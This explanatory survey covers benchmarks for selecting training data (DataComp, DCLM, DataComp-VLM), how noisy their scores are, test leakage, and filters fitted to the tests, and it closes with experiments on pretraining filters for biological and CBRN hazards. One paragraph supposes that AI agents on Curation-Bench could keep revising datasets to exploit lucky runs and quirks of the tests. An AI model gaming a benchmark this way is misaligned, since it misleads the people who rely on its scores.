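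Runs below DCLM's smallest scale, 400M-1x, which uses 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, look even noisier. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) lists baseline CORE scores at three smaller compute budgets. Their standard deviation was 0.6 points at 10¹⁸ operations, 1.5 at 3 × 10¹⁸ and 0.8 at 9 × 10¹⁸.

There is less evidence for larger models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of training for a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times, each with a different set of data. The standard deviation was up to 0.9 points on single tasks but only 0.1 points on the average over ten tasks. The runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so complete repeats would probably vary more.

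Some methods of building a dataset are random as well. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) includes models trained on documents drawn at random from FineWeb-Edu. For models with 3.33 billion parameters, scores on the paper's own tests had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across three different draws and 0.09 across three training runs on one draw. At 1.34 billion parameters, the standard deviation was 0.26 across draws and 0.41 across training runs. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but a competitor who repeats only the training could miss much of the variation.

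Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to estimate noise without repeating anything. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. They then compared the variation between these models with the variation between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Tests that varied more between models also varied more between the final checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.) A single run can therefore show which tests are noisy. For each test, they define

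noise = standard deviation over the final checkpoints / mean score

signal = (highest score of any model − lowest score of any model) / mean score

and divide the signal by the noise. Neither quantity alone was a good guide to whether small models would rank corpora correctly, but the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge show why both parts matter. On HellaSwag, the checkpoints of one model agree closely, but so do the scores of different models. On ARC Challenge, different corpora give clearly different scores, but one model's accuracy can move by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

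The ratio also suggests ways to improve a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full exam. Averaging each model's scores over its final checkpoints raised decision accuracy for a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio can also indicate badly made questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak.

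### Test questions in the training data

If test questions leak into a training set, the model can memorise the answers, and the dataset will look better than it is. Gadre and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing near-copies of test images before they released CommonPool. They used a copy detector that had won a Facebook competition. It turns each image into a vector, and they discarded any web image whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.604 with that of a test image. The detector recognises copies that someone has compressed, recoloured or drawn over, though it struggles with heavily stretched ones. On the competition's images, 90% of its matches at this threshold were correct, and it found 80% of the true copies. An OpenAI CLIP model set to the same 90% precision found only 2%.

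Some test images have therefore probably survived in the pool. The search also seems to have removed many images that were similar to test images but weren't copies. It flagged 2.8% of the 16.8 billion downloads, or about 470 million images, which is an average of some 670 for each of the roughly 700,000 test images.

DCLM's organisers left test questions in their pool. They ask competitors to report any overlap and planned to check the highest-scoring entries themselves. To find out whether leaks had helped DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues searched it for pages that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options. For MMLU, they matched only the last sentence of each question, which found more leaks but also many false matches. They then deleted the matching text and trained new models at the 7B-2x scale.

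| Test | Original dataset | Overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| HellaSwag | 77.9% | 78.4% |

Neither score fell, so copied questions are unlikely to explain the dataset's good results on these two tests. The small rises mean little. Li and colleagues report 50.8% on MMLU elsewhere for the same dataset and scale, so a difference of about a point may be noise. Their search for copied questions would also miss reworded ones.

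*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for very large text collections, classes 277 of 1,000 sampled MMLU questions as "dirty" in DCLM-Baseline, meaning that most of their text appears there. For SQuAD, a reading test in CORE, the figure is 401 of 1,000. Li and colleagues flagged only 0.007% of DCLM-Baseline's documents for MMLU overlap. The two findings are compatible because a few web pages can contain many exam questions.

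Overlap does not necessarily raise scores. SQuAD and BoolQ both overlap heavily with the training data, but on each of them Li and colleagues' model did slightly better on the questions with less overlap. This may be partly because a 7B-2x run trains on 276 billion tokens, about 7% of the full DCLM-Baseline, and so leaves out most of the leaked copies. A developer who trains on the whole dataset would include them.

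Competitors can also overfit to public tests without any leak, by trying many filters and submitting the best. If someone built ten equally good datasets at DCLM's 400M-1x scale, where the standard deviation is 0.37 points per run, the best of the ten would score about 0.6 points above its true level on average. Gadre and colleagues kept three test sets secret for this reason and planned to release them after a year. A filter that fits the public tests too closely should do worse on the secret ones. Secret tests are less useful against a lucky training run, because the same model may do well on them too, and only retraining would show that the score was lucky. Once the tests are released, competitors can tune to them as well.

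## Which filters won at release, and what beat them later

DataComp's best filter at release raised ImageNet accuracy at medium scale from 17.6% to 29.7%, and by 2025 the record was 40.1%. The average over all 38 tests has risen less, from 25.8% with no filter to 32.8% with the best filter at release and 38.8% at the top of the leaderboard in 2025. Some of this progress comes from better data and some from choosing data that resemble the tests.

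### DataComp's baselines

Gadre and colleagues tried six simple approaches to filtering, with many variations. These are the main results at medium scale, which most later entries used, and at the largest scale.

| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet, medium | Average, medium | ImageNet, xlarge | Average, xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.6% | 25.8% | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's rules | 10% | 23.0% | 29.2% | 75.5% | 63.6% |
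| Top 30% by CLIP score | 30% | 27.3% | 32.8% | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Image clusters and top 30% by CLIP score | 11% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The combined filter in the last row keeps images that resemble ImageNet's, so its top score on ImageNet is unsurprising. At medium scale, that is its only clear advantage over the plain CLIP-score filter, which it ties on the average and trails on retrieval (23.1% against 25.1%). At xlarge scale, it leads the plain filter on all three measures.

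The xlarge selection became DataComp-1B. With the same architecture and compute, a model trained on it beat one trained on OpenAI's private image-text pairs by 3.7 points on ImageNet. The improvement over LAION-2B came from the filter, not a better crawl. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION-2B's rules to their own pool at large scale, the resulting model scored 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B itself.

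DataComp also tested adding outside data. At the large scale, adding four public caption collections to a CLIP-filtered selection raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. At xlarge, adding 109 million outside pairs, less than 1% of the pool's size, raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points.

DataComp's main results give the combined filter 29.7% ImageNet accuracy at medium scale, but Shechter and Carmon list 30.5% under the same name. The retrieval score differs too (25.0% against 23.1%), as do the other category scores, so this isn't a misprint. Only the average is the same. Shechter and Carmon's scores probably come from another version of the filter or another training run. They may come from a version that uses CLIP scores from the smaller ViT-B/32 model, since those scores did better than ViT-L/14's when Gadre and colleagues used them alone at this scale. The filter that produced DataComp-1B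 scored 29.7%, so that is the figure to compare later entries with.

### DCLM's baselines

For DCLM, Li and colleagues first cleaned the web text with RefinedWeb's rules, then compared, at the 1B-1x scale, ways of picking the best remaining documents.

| Filter | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | All the cleaned text | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup | One document from each group with nearly the same meaning | 27.1 |
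| Classifier on text vectors | Documents whose vectors resemble those of good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Documents that a language model rates as useful for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Text that a simple language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Text on which a language model's best guesses are confident | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | Documents whose words and word pairs resemble those of good examples | 30.2 |

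The winning filter, fastText, is one of the simplest. It gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a learned vector, averages the vectors over the document and applies a linear classifier. It ignores word order beyond those pairs, and it needs little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens.

The choice of good examples made the difference. The best set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, with highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues compared it with more traditional choices at the 7B-1x scale, using their lower learning rate.

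| Good examples | Share kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

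Changing the classifier's training examples changes the CORE score by as much as 6.3 points, while loosening the threshold from 10% to 20% lowers it by 2.3. Without the classifier, the score was 38.3 at the same learning rate, which is higher than with a classifier that selected Wikipedia-like prose.

The winning examples are mostly questions or instructions with answers, as are many of DCLM's tests. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the format, especially on MMLU, where DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu disappears under whole-answer scoring. Format is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because CORE also includes tasks such as continuing a passage.

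Li and colleagues also tested the common practice of adding curated sources to web text. They mixed RedPajama's Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts with several web datasets at the 1B-1x scale.

| Web dataset | CORE alone | CORE with curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding curated sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub improved the CORE scores of the weaker web datasets but lowered the score of the best one, DCLM-Baseline. Because the training budget is fixed, each curated document replaces a web document, and the web documents in DCLM-Baseline were more useful for CORE. This result depends on the tests in CORE. None of them involves writing a program, so they are unlikely to show much of the benefit of training on code.

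### The 2023 challenge

The first contest took place at ICCV 2023, a computer vision conference. ByteDance's entry at medium scale, *The Devil is in the Details*, is useful because the team trained at least ten models on each version of its dataset and reported the averages. Each row adds a step to the one above.

| Step | Distinct pairs | Average over 38 tests | ImageNet | Digit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
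| Remove duplicates, bad captions and odd-shaped images | 96 million | 27.4% | 19.8% | 8.9% |
| Remove pairs whose image and caption don't match | 54 million | 32.2% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Favour images that resemble the test tasks | 24 million | 35.2% | 31.8% | 14.1% |
| Repeat the best-matched pairs | 24 million | 35.3% | 32.3% | 12.2% |
| Remove images with nearly the same content | 22 million | 35.9% | 32.9% | 12.2% |
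| Add images that contain digits | 23 million | 36.2% | 31.8% | 30.4% |

In the matching step, the team flipped every image before scoring it, to lower the scores of images that match their caption only because they contain its words. OpenAI's CLIP models were not trained on mirrored images, so they read mirrored text poorly but still recognise mirrored objects, such as a shoe.

The third step uses the training images of 22 of the 38 test tasks. The team took 100,000 clusters of images, measured how similar each was to those training images, and drew more pairs from the closer clusters. This added 3.0 points to the average and 5.3 to ImageNet, but lowered retrieval by a point. The rules allow using the training images this way, and a developer who wanted a model for those tasks would do the same. For anyone else, the gain overstates how much the data improved.

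Adding digit images shows fitting in its purest form. Two of the 38 tests ask the model to read digits, and earlier versions did little better than guessing. The team used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to find 1.6 million pictures with digits in them. Accuracy on the two digit tests rose by 18.2 points, which by itself should have added almost 1 point to the overall average (2 × 18.2 / 38). The average rose by only 0.3, so the other 36 tests must have lost about 0.7 points each. The dataset moved up the ranking while getting slightly worse at most of what the benchmark measures. (The experiment also shows how strongly a narrow ability can depend on a small share of the data, which matters for hazard filters.)

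The team reports beating the best original baseline by over 4 points in average score. That lead is for the best of its ten runs, which scored 37.1% against the baseline's 32.8%. Averaged over all ten runs, the lead is 3.4 points.

Entrants can add the test tasks' training data directly only in the open-data track. Yokoo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge*, the entry from LINE, a Japanese internet company. At small scale, the entry developed as follows.

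| Dataset | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| Pool with improved captions, top 50% | 7.4% | 19.7% |
| Add public captioned images | 8.0% | 20.1% |
| Add training images from eight test tasks | 7.4% | 23.5% |
| Repeat one of those eight sets, MNIST, three times | 7.2% | 24.2% |

For the second row, the team used BLIP-2 to write a new caption for each image and kept whichever caption matched the image better. Both scores rose, and nothing in this step came from the test tasks, so it looks like a real improvement in the data. In the last two rows, by contrast, ImageNet accuracy fell while the average rose by 4.1 points, out of the entry's total gain of 7.9. Repeating training images from MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, raised accuracy on that test from 43% to 75%. Averaged over 38 tests, that adds 0.8 points, more than the entire gain in the last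 row.

At medium scale, the same approach averaged 39.8%, above the filtering track's record of 38.8%, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 32.6%. Despite the higher average, the breakdown gives little reason to think that the LINE dataset was the best general training set.

### Filters trained on private data

The next advance came from a better filter model. In *Data Filtering Networks* (2024), Fang, Jose and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained a CLIP model to be used only for scoring image-text pairs. They started from OpenAI's weights and continued training on 357 million private pairs with captions that people had checked. They then fine-tuned the model on the training images of ImageNet and of two captioned collections, MS COCO and Flickr30k, which are also test tasks in DataComp. They kept the highest-scoring 15% of the pool. Several leading entries used this filter, called DFN.

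Three of the teams found that better image models did not always make better filters. Yokoo and colleagues ranked twelve models by the datasets they selected at small scale, and a very large CLIP model came last or nearly last, with an average of 15.4% against 17.1% for OpenAI's small ViT-B/32. ByteDance's team also got disappointing results from another large model. Fang and colleagues found that a model with ImageNet accuracy about 30% below that of OpenAI's could filter equally well.

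The cleanliness of the filter's own training data matters more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a good public collection, and replaced a growing share of them with raw web pairs. The models' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but their value as filters dropped as soon as the mix included even a small share of raw data. A plausible reason is that a model trained on mismatched captions learns to accept them.

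At medium scale, DFN scored 37.1% on ImageNet, 7.4 points above the original baseline. Its average score across tasks was 37.3%, 4.5 points above the baseline. Results from before and after the fine-tuning help distinguish gains due to better data from gains due to fitting the tests.

| Dataset | ImageNet, large | Average, large | ImageNet, xlarge | Average, xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original combined filter | 63.1% | 53.7% | 79.2% | 66.3% |
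| DFN before fine-tuning | 62.4% | 55.0% | 78.7% | 66.6% |
| DFN after fine-tuning | 67.8% | 56.0% | 81.4% | 66.9% |

Before fine-tuning, DFN had a better average than the original filter but slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. This is a good result given that the original filter selects for similarity to ImageNet and this version of DFN did not. Fine-tuning added 5.4 points on ImageNet at large scale but only 1.0 on the average. About 0.8 of that 1.0 comes from ImageNet, its six related tests and the three retrieval tests, two of which use MS COCO and Flickr30k. So the private pairs improved the data fairly broadly, and most of the large gain on ImageNet came from targeting ImageNet.

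Fang and colleagues found that tuning the filter on ImageNet's training images raised accuracy on ImageNet, on a close copy of it, and on tests with sketches, artistic renderings or objects in unusual positions. Adding the same images directly to the dataset raised accuracy on the first two but not on the others. The filter picks web images that resemble ImageNet's but are more varied.

Fang and colleagues also tested their CLIP model outside the benchmark, using it to process images in a system that answers questions about them. On three question-answering tests, the system scored between 1.3 and 2.8 points higher than it did with OpenAI's CLIP model. DataComp's 38 tests include nothing of this kind, so fitting to them can't explain the gain. But because the comparison was with a model trained on OpenAI's data, it does not show that DFN's selection beats DataComp-1B for this purpose.

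Shechter and Carmon built their own version of DFN, replacing its private collection of 357 million pairs with a public one of about 12 million. On the same downloaded pool, Apple's selection scored 36.7% on ImageNet and 36.4% on average, while the public version scored 34.2% and 34.8%. The differences of 2.5 and 1.6 points are a rough estimate of the private-data advantage, which could be too high because the two filters also differ in training length and other settings. The public version still relies partly on private data, because both filters start from OpenAI's CLIP weights, which anyone can download but which were trained on private data.

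Apple released the list of selected pairs, but some links have died, so *HQ-CLIP* (2025) could obtain only 14.7 million of the 19.2 million pairs in the medium version.

### Stacking earlier selections

Once teams had published their selections, others could combine them. HYPE (Kim, Chun and colleagues, 2024) adds to the CLIP score a measure of how specific the image and the caption each are, so a vague caption such as "nice view" lowers a pair's score. A model trained on HYPE's selection alone scored 33.8% on ImageNet, below DFN's result, while one trained on the two selections combined scored 38.2%.

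Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, looked for a way to get more out of existing CLIP models. They noticed that some captions score well with almost any picture, for instance because they contain the word "image" or "photo". Their remedy compares a pair's similarity with how well its image and caption match everything else in a random batch. With u for image vectors, v for text vectors and τ for CLIP's temperature, the score of pair i is

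uᵢ·vᵢ − (τ/2) [ log Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ]

The first term is the ordinary CLIP score. The bracket grows when the image fits many captions or the caption fits many images, which lowers the overall score. The whole expression is CLIP's training loss with the sign reversed and rescaled by τ, hence the name NegCLIPLoss. The team averages the result over ten random batches, which adds very little computation.

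A second score, NormSim, uses the training images of test tasks. One version takes the highest similarity between a web image and any of those images:

NormSim(i) = max over target images t of (uₜ·uᵢ)

Together, the two scores beat the best baseline that used only OpenAI's larger CLIP model by 5.3 points on ImageNet and 2.8 on the average. Wang, Chen and colleagues then replaced the tasks' training images with a substitute drawn from the pool, so that the filter used no information about the tests. The gain on the average was still 1.9 points. By this measure, about two-thirds of the improvement came from better data and a third from using information about the tasks.

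Their best entry combined their own selection with HYPE's and DFN's. The scores below come from Shechter and Carmon, who retrained the main entries on a single download of the pool.

| Selection | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIPLoss with NormSim | 33.3% | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| DFN | 36.7% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| HYPE and DFN | 37.2% | 28.7% | 36.8% |
| DFN and NegCLIPLoss | 37.1% | 28.5% | 37.8% |
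| All three | 38.1% | 28.4% | 37.8% |

Combining all three filters adds 1.4 points to DFN's scores on both ImageNet and the average. Fitting to ImageNet usually raises the ImageNet score far more than the average, so this even gain suggests a broader improvement. The teams concatenate the filters' lists without removing duplicates, which gives more weight to pairs that several filters chose. A pair chosen by all three appears three times, and the model sees it about ten times in training, compared with five to seven times for a pair under a typical filter.

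Stacking also makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret, because an entry built from earlier entries depends on DFN's private data and whatever fitting went into each part. The table can show that NegCLIPLoss improves results when added to DFN, but the leaderboard's top score doesn't measure NegCLIPLoss on its own.

### Learning what each pair is worth

Shechter and Carmon's method, Filter Like You Test (FLYT), replaces rules of thumb about good pairs with direct feedback from a test task. It trains two models together. A *scoring model* gives every pair in a batch a score s, and a softmax turns the scores into weights w that add up to one. A *reference model*, itself a CLIP model, takes one training step with parameters θ on the weighted batch:

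θ′ = θ − η ∇L_web(θ, w)

Then the updated reference model classifies a batch of ImageNet training images, with loss L_task(θ′). Since θ′ depends on the weights, the gradient of this loss can flow back through the training step to the scoring model. Pairs that improved the reference model at the task score higher next time, and pairs that made it worse score lower.

On its own, FLYT scored only 31.6% on ImageNet and 32.3% on the average, about level with DataComp's original baseline. It did much better at combining other people's filters. Shechter and Carmon collected twelve scores, including their public version of DFN and the parts of HYPE and NegCLIPLoss, and used the same feedback to learn how much weight to give each.

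| Way of combining the twelve scores | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| Put them on a common scale, then add them up | 34.4% | 36.1% |
| Learn the weights | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| Learn the weights and repeat the best pairs (penalty 0.15) | 40.1% | 37.5% |
| Learn the weights and repeat the best pairs (penalty 0.25) | 39.5% | 37.8% |

The first three rows keep the top fifth of the pool. Learning the weights improves both scores. Some weak filters were valuable in the mixture. Removing two simple classifiers, which were among the worst performers alone, lowered the average by 1.6 points, more than removing any other group.

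The last two rows use the penalised draws described earlier, in which some pairs appear up to 56 times. With a penalty of 0.15, ImageNet and its six related tests account for 0.38 of the 0.4 points gained in the average, while retrieval fell from 31.0% to 29.2%. The last 0.4 points of the 40.1% record therefore come from heavy repetition of pairs that help with ImageNet.

The larger penalty spreads the training over 29.4 million distinct pairs instead of 25.7 million. ImageNet accuracy falls by 0.6 points, but retrieval returns to 31.0% and the average matches the best stacked entry's 37.8% on the same pool. This is arguably the better dataset, even though the method became known for its ImageNet score, which is higher with the smaller penalty. The result also shows that a team can match the private-data entries with downloadable models.

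Fitting to the tests is harder to recognise in FLYT than in the digit experiment, because the method never puts ImageNet's images into the dataset. Shechter and Carmon tried giving the scoring model the training sets of 22 test tasks instead of ImageNet alone, but the average score didn't improve. When they gave all 22 tasks equal weight, the average fell by about two points, possibly because some tasks have only around a thousand images. So using data from more of the test tasks doesn't necessarily raise the score, at least with this method.

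The small scale provides a further check. Shechter and Carmon left it until the end of the project and reused the weights they had learned at medium scale, changing only the sampling settings. They reached 8.0% on ImageNet and 18.5% on the average. The best earlier entries had 6.4% and 18.2%, so ImageNet accuracy again improved much more than the average.

### Whether medium-scale progress carries over

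Few teams have shown results beyond medium scale, which is understandable because an xlarge run takes about a thousand times as much compute as a medium one. ByteDance competed at medium, LINE mostly at small, and Shechter and Carmon at small and medium because they lacked the resources for more. DFN is an exception, with results at medium, large and xlarge, like DataComp's own baselines. As a result, the scale with the most leaderboard entries is too small for training a real product.

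The evidence is mixed on whether gains at medium scale transfer to larger scales. Shechter and Carmon expect their method's gains to transfer, because progress at medium scale usually has. ByteDance's team got inconsistent results when it applied its medium-scale methods to the large pool, and saw the same among other leaderboard entries. DFN's lead over the original combined filter can be measured at three scales.

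| Scale | ImageNet lead | Cut in ImageNet errors | Lead on the average | Cut in the average's shortfall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7.4 points | 11% | 4.5 points | 7% |
| Large | 4.7 points | 13% | 2.3 points | 5% |
| Xlarge | 2.2 points | 11% | 0.6 points | 2% |

DFN's leads on ImageNet and on the average both shrink in points at full scale. But a model that is already 79% accurate has less room to improve, and as a share of the remaining errors, the ImageNet lead stays about constant while the lead on the average still shrinks. So the part of DFN's advantage that remains at full scale is mostly the part aimed at ImageNet. This compares only one filter with one baseline, and a difference of 0.6 points could easily change from one run to another.

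### DCLM beyond its leaderboard

DCLM also has a leaderboard, which the project's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes as regularly updated with community submissions. But several influential projects borrowed from DCLM without treating it as a contest.

- **The dataset.** The Allen Institute for AI used DCLM-Baseline for about 3.7 of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the main pretraining mixture of OLMo 2, its open language model.
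- **The filter.** *Nemotron-CC* (2024), from Nvidia, describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens taken afresh from Common Crawl. Its builders used DCLM's fastText classifier as one of three quality filters and had language models rewrite or expand some of the text, which produced 1.9 trillion of the tokens.
- **The pool and the recipe.** *Organize the Web* (2025) introduces WebOrganizer, which sorts pages by topic and by format, such as tutorial or news article. Its creators chose new proportions of these categories and tested them with DCLM's 1B-1x recipe.
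- **The scales.** *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes how a language model can rewrite pages that a filter would discard. Compared with filtered web text alone, adding the rewritten pages raised the average over 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points at DCLM's 1B, 3B and 7B scales.

The longest training runs would have to repeat DCLM-Baseline several times, a weakness that can't show up on a leaderboard with a fixed training budget. Nemotron-CC addresses this by keeping more distinct text. Its highest-quality subset also beat DCLM-Baseline by 5.6 points on MMLU in a shorter comparison, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. That result doesn't compare filters on the same pool, because the two datasets come from different crawls and Nemotron-CC includes synthetic text.

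The results for rewritten text are closer to the benchmark's original purpose because they use DCLM's recipe and scales. The growing gains are encouraging, since many filters lose their advantage as models get larger. But the score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from knowledge that the rewriting model added.

### Newer benchmarks with the same design

The closest successor, *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), covers vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. Its team, which includes several of DataComp's original organisers, assembled 160 existing datasets totalling 6 trillion tokens. These are of four types: captioned images, documents that mix text and pictures, plain text, and instructions with answers. Competitors train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens, and the organisers test them on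 up to 52 tasks.

Unlike DataComp and DCLM, Farina and colleagues report as their main finding that the proportions of the four data types matter more than filtering within them. Mixtures with a lot of instruction data did better than mixtures with a lot of captions, and the advantage grew with scale. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the group's own dataset scored 63.6% on 33 core tasks, 5.4 points more than with FineVision, the best open alternative. One likely reason filtering mattered less here is that CommonPool and DCLM-Pool are mostly raw web data, from which a filter can remove a great deal of rubbish, while the builders of these 160 datasets had usually removed some of it already.

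Datasets that emphasize instruction data may score higher partly because instructions with answers resemble the tests more than captions do. A developer who wants a model that answers questions still has good reason to train on instruction data.

DCVLR, a competition for data that teach models to reason about images, fixes the recipe for fine-tuning an existing model rather than training one from scratch. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) describes an entry of 1,000 examples, chosen largely by difficulty, to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. The results were very uneven.

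| Test | Questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveXivTQA | 7,913 | 56.8% | 74.5% |
| VMCBench | 1,000 | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 5,929 | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Omni3DBench | 501 | 34.8% | 32.6% |

The score on one test rose by 17.7 points, while scores on the other three fell by about two points each. A thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model that much about a subject, but they can teach it how to present its answers, which may be what happened here, as with DCLM's model on school mathematics. The average gain across the four tests is 3.1 points, all of it from the one test that improved.

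Other recent benchmarks test how well AI systems select or prepare training data. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) scores language models on constructing training data and judging its quality, and measures both by the performance of models trained on the result. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) introduces Curation-Bench, in which AI agents build a dataset, see how a model trained on it scores under a recipe they can't change, and then try again. One of its tasks is DataComp's small filtering track with the original settings, although only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs were still available.

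Agents make the weaknesses of a public score more urgent. A human team at DataComp's small scale might train a few dozen models, but an agent can keep revising its dataset for as long as someone pays for the compute. Each revision is another chance to raise the score through a lucky run or a quirk of the tests. To come up with ByteDance's digit images, a person had to read the list of tasks and notice a weak spot. An agent with the scores for each task could look for every such spot.

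## What experiments with hazard filters have measured so far

Since August 2025, several teams have trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data to measure what a hazard filter does. The filters usually lowered the models' scores on hazard tests with little loss of general ability. But each team used its own data, recipe and tests, so the results don't show whose filter is best.

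### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated copy of DCLM-Baseline, so this text had already passed a quality filter before the team applied the hazard filter. The last 50 billion mixed more of the same text with scientific papers, Wikipedia, and instructions with answers. The team included extra science so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on the hazard test for a drop to be visible.

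The filter has two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The team kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and clears those that look harmless.

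The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. Adding the classifier reduced the final-stage figure to 4.96%. Even with both the blocklist and the classifier in use throughout, filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data.

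The hazard test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Its serious flaw is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, and removed them, leaving 868 "robust" questions. They also made a 1,076-question version for whole-answer scoring, which presents each option to the model separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

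| Filter, main stage | Filter, final stage | Robust questions | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
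| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter clearly worked. Scores on the robust questions fell by 6 to 9 points, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately. The general average barely fell in one case and rose in the others. The largest rise, 1.8 points, is weak evidence that hazard filtering improves a model, because almost all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

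It is much harder to say which of the four filters is best. The two hazard tests rank them in nearly opposite orders (rank correlation −0.8). With around a thousand questions per test, each score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Most of the differences between the filters are no larger than this standard error.

The blocklist terms also came from a collection of papers that includes papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The filter is therefore partly fitted to its test, like the DataComp filters that select images resembling ImageNet's. It might do worse on dangerous knowledge that those papers don't cover.

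The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training did. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. The team released its models, code and training data, but withheld the documents it had removed.

### A better classifier can make a worse filter

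In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The methods ranged from matching a list of names to asking a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a document broke a written set of rules.

They first compared the classifiers by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags). Since they had no labelled documents, they had language models write harmful and harmless examples. The prompted Claude model came first with 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team used the small model as the main filter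 and tested two additions to it by pretraining new models:

- **The small model with the list of names** did about as well as the small model alone.
- **The small model followed by the prompted Claude model** did worse than the small model alone, and slightly increased the score on hazardous questions.

The classifier with the best F1 score made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic examples, and that the boundaries of harmful content may be hard to specify in a prompt. The result supports comparing filters by training models on the data they keep, as DataComp and DCLM do.

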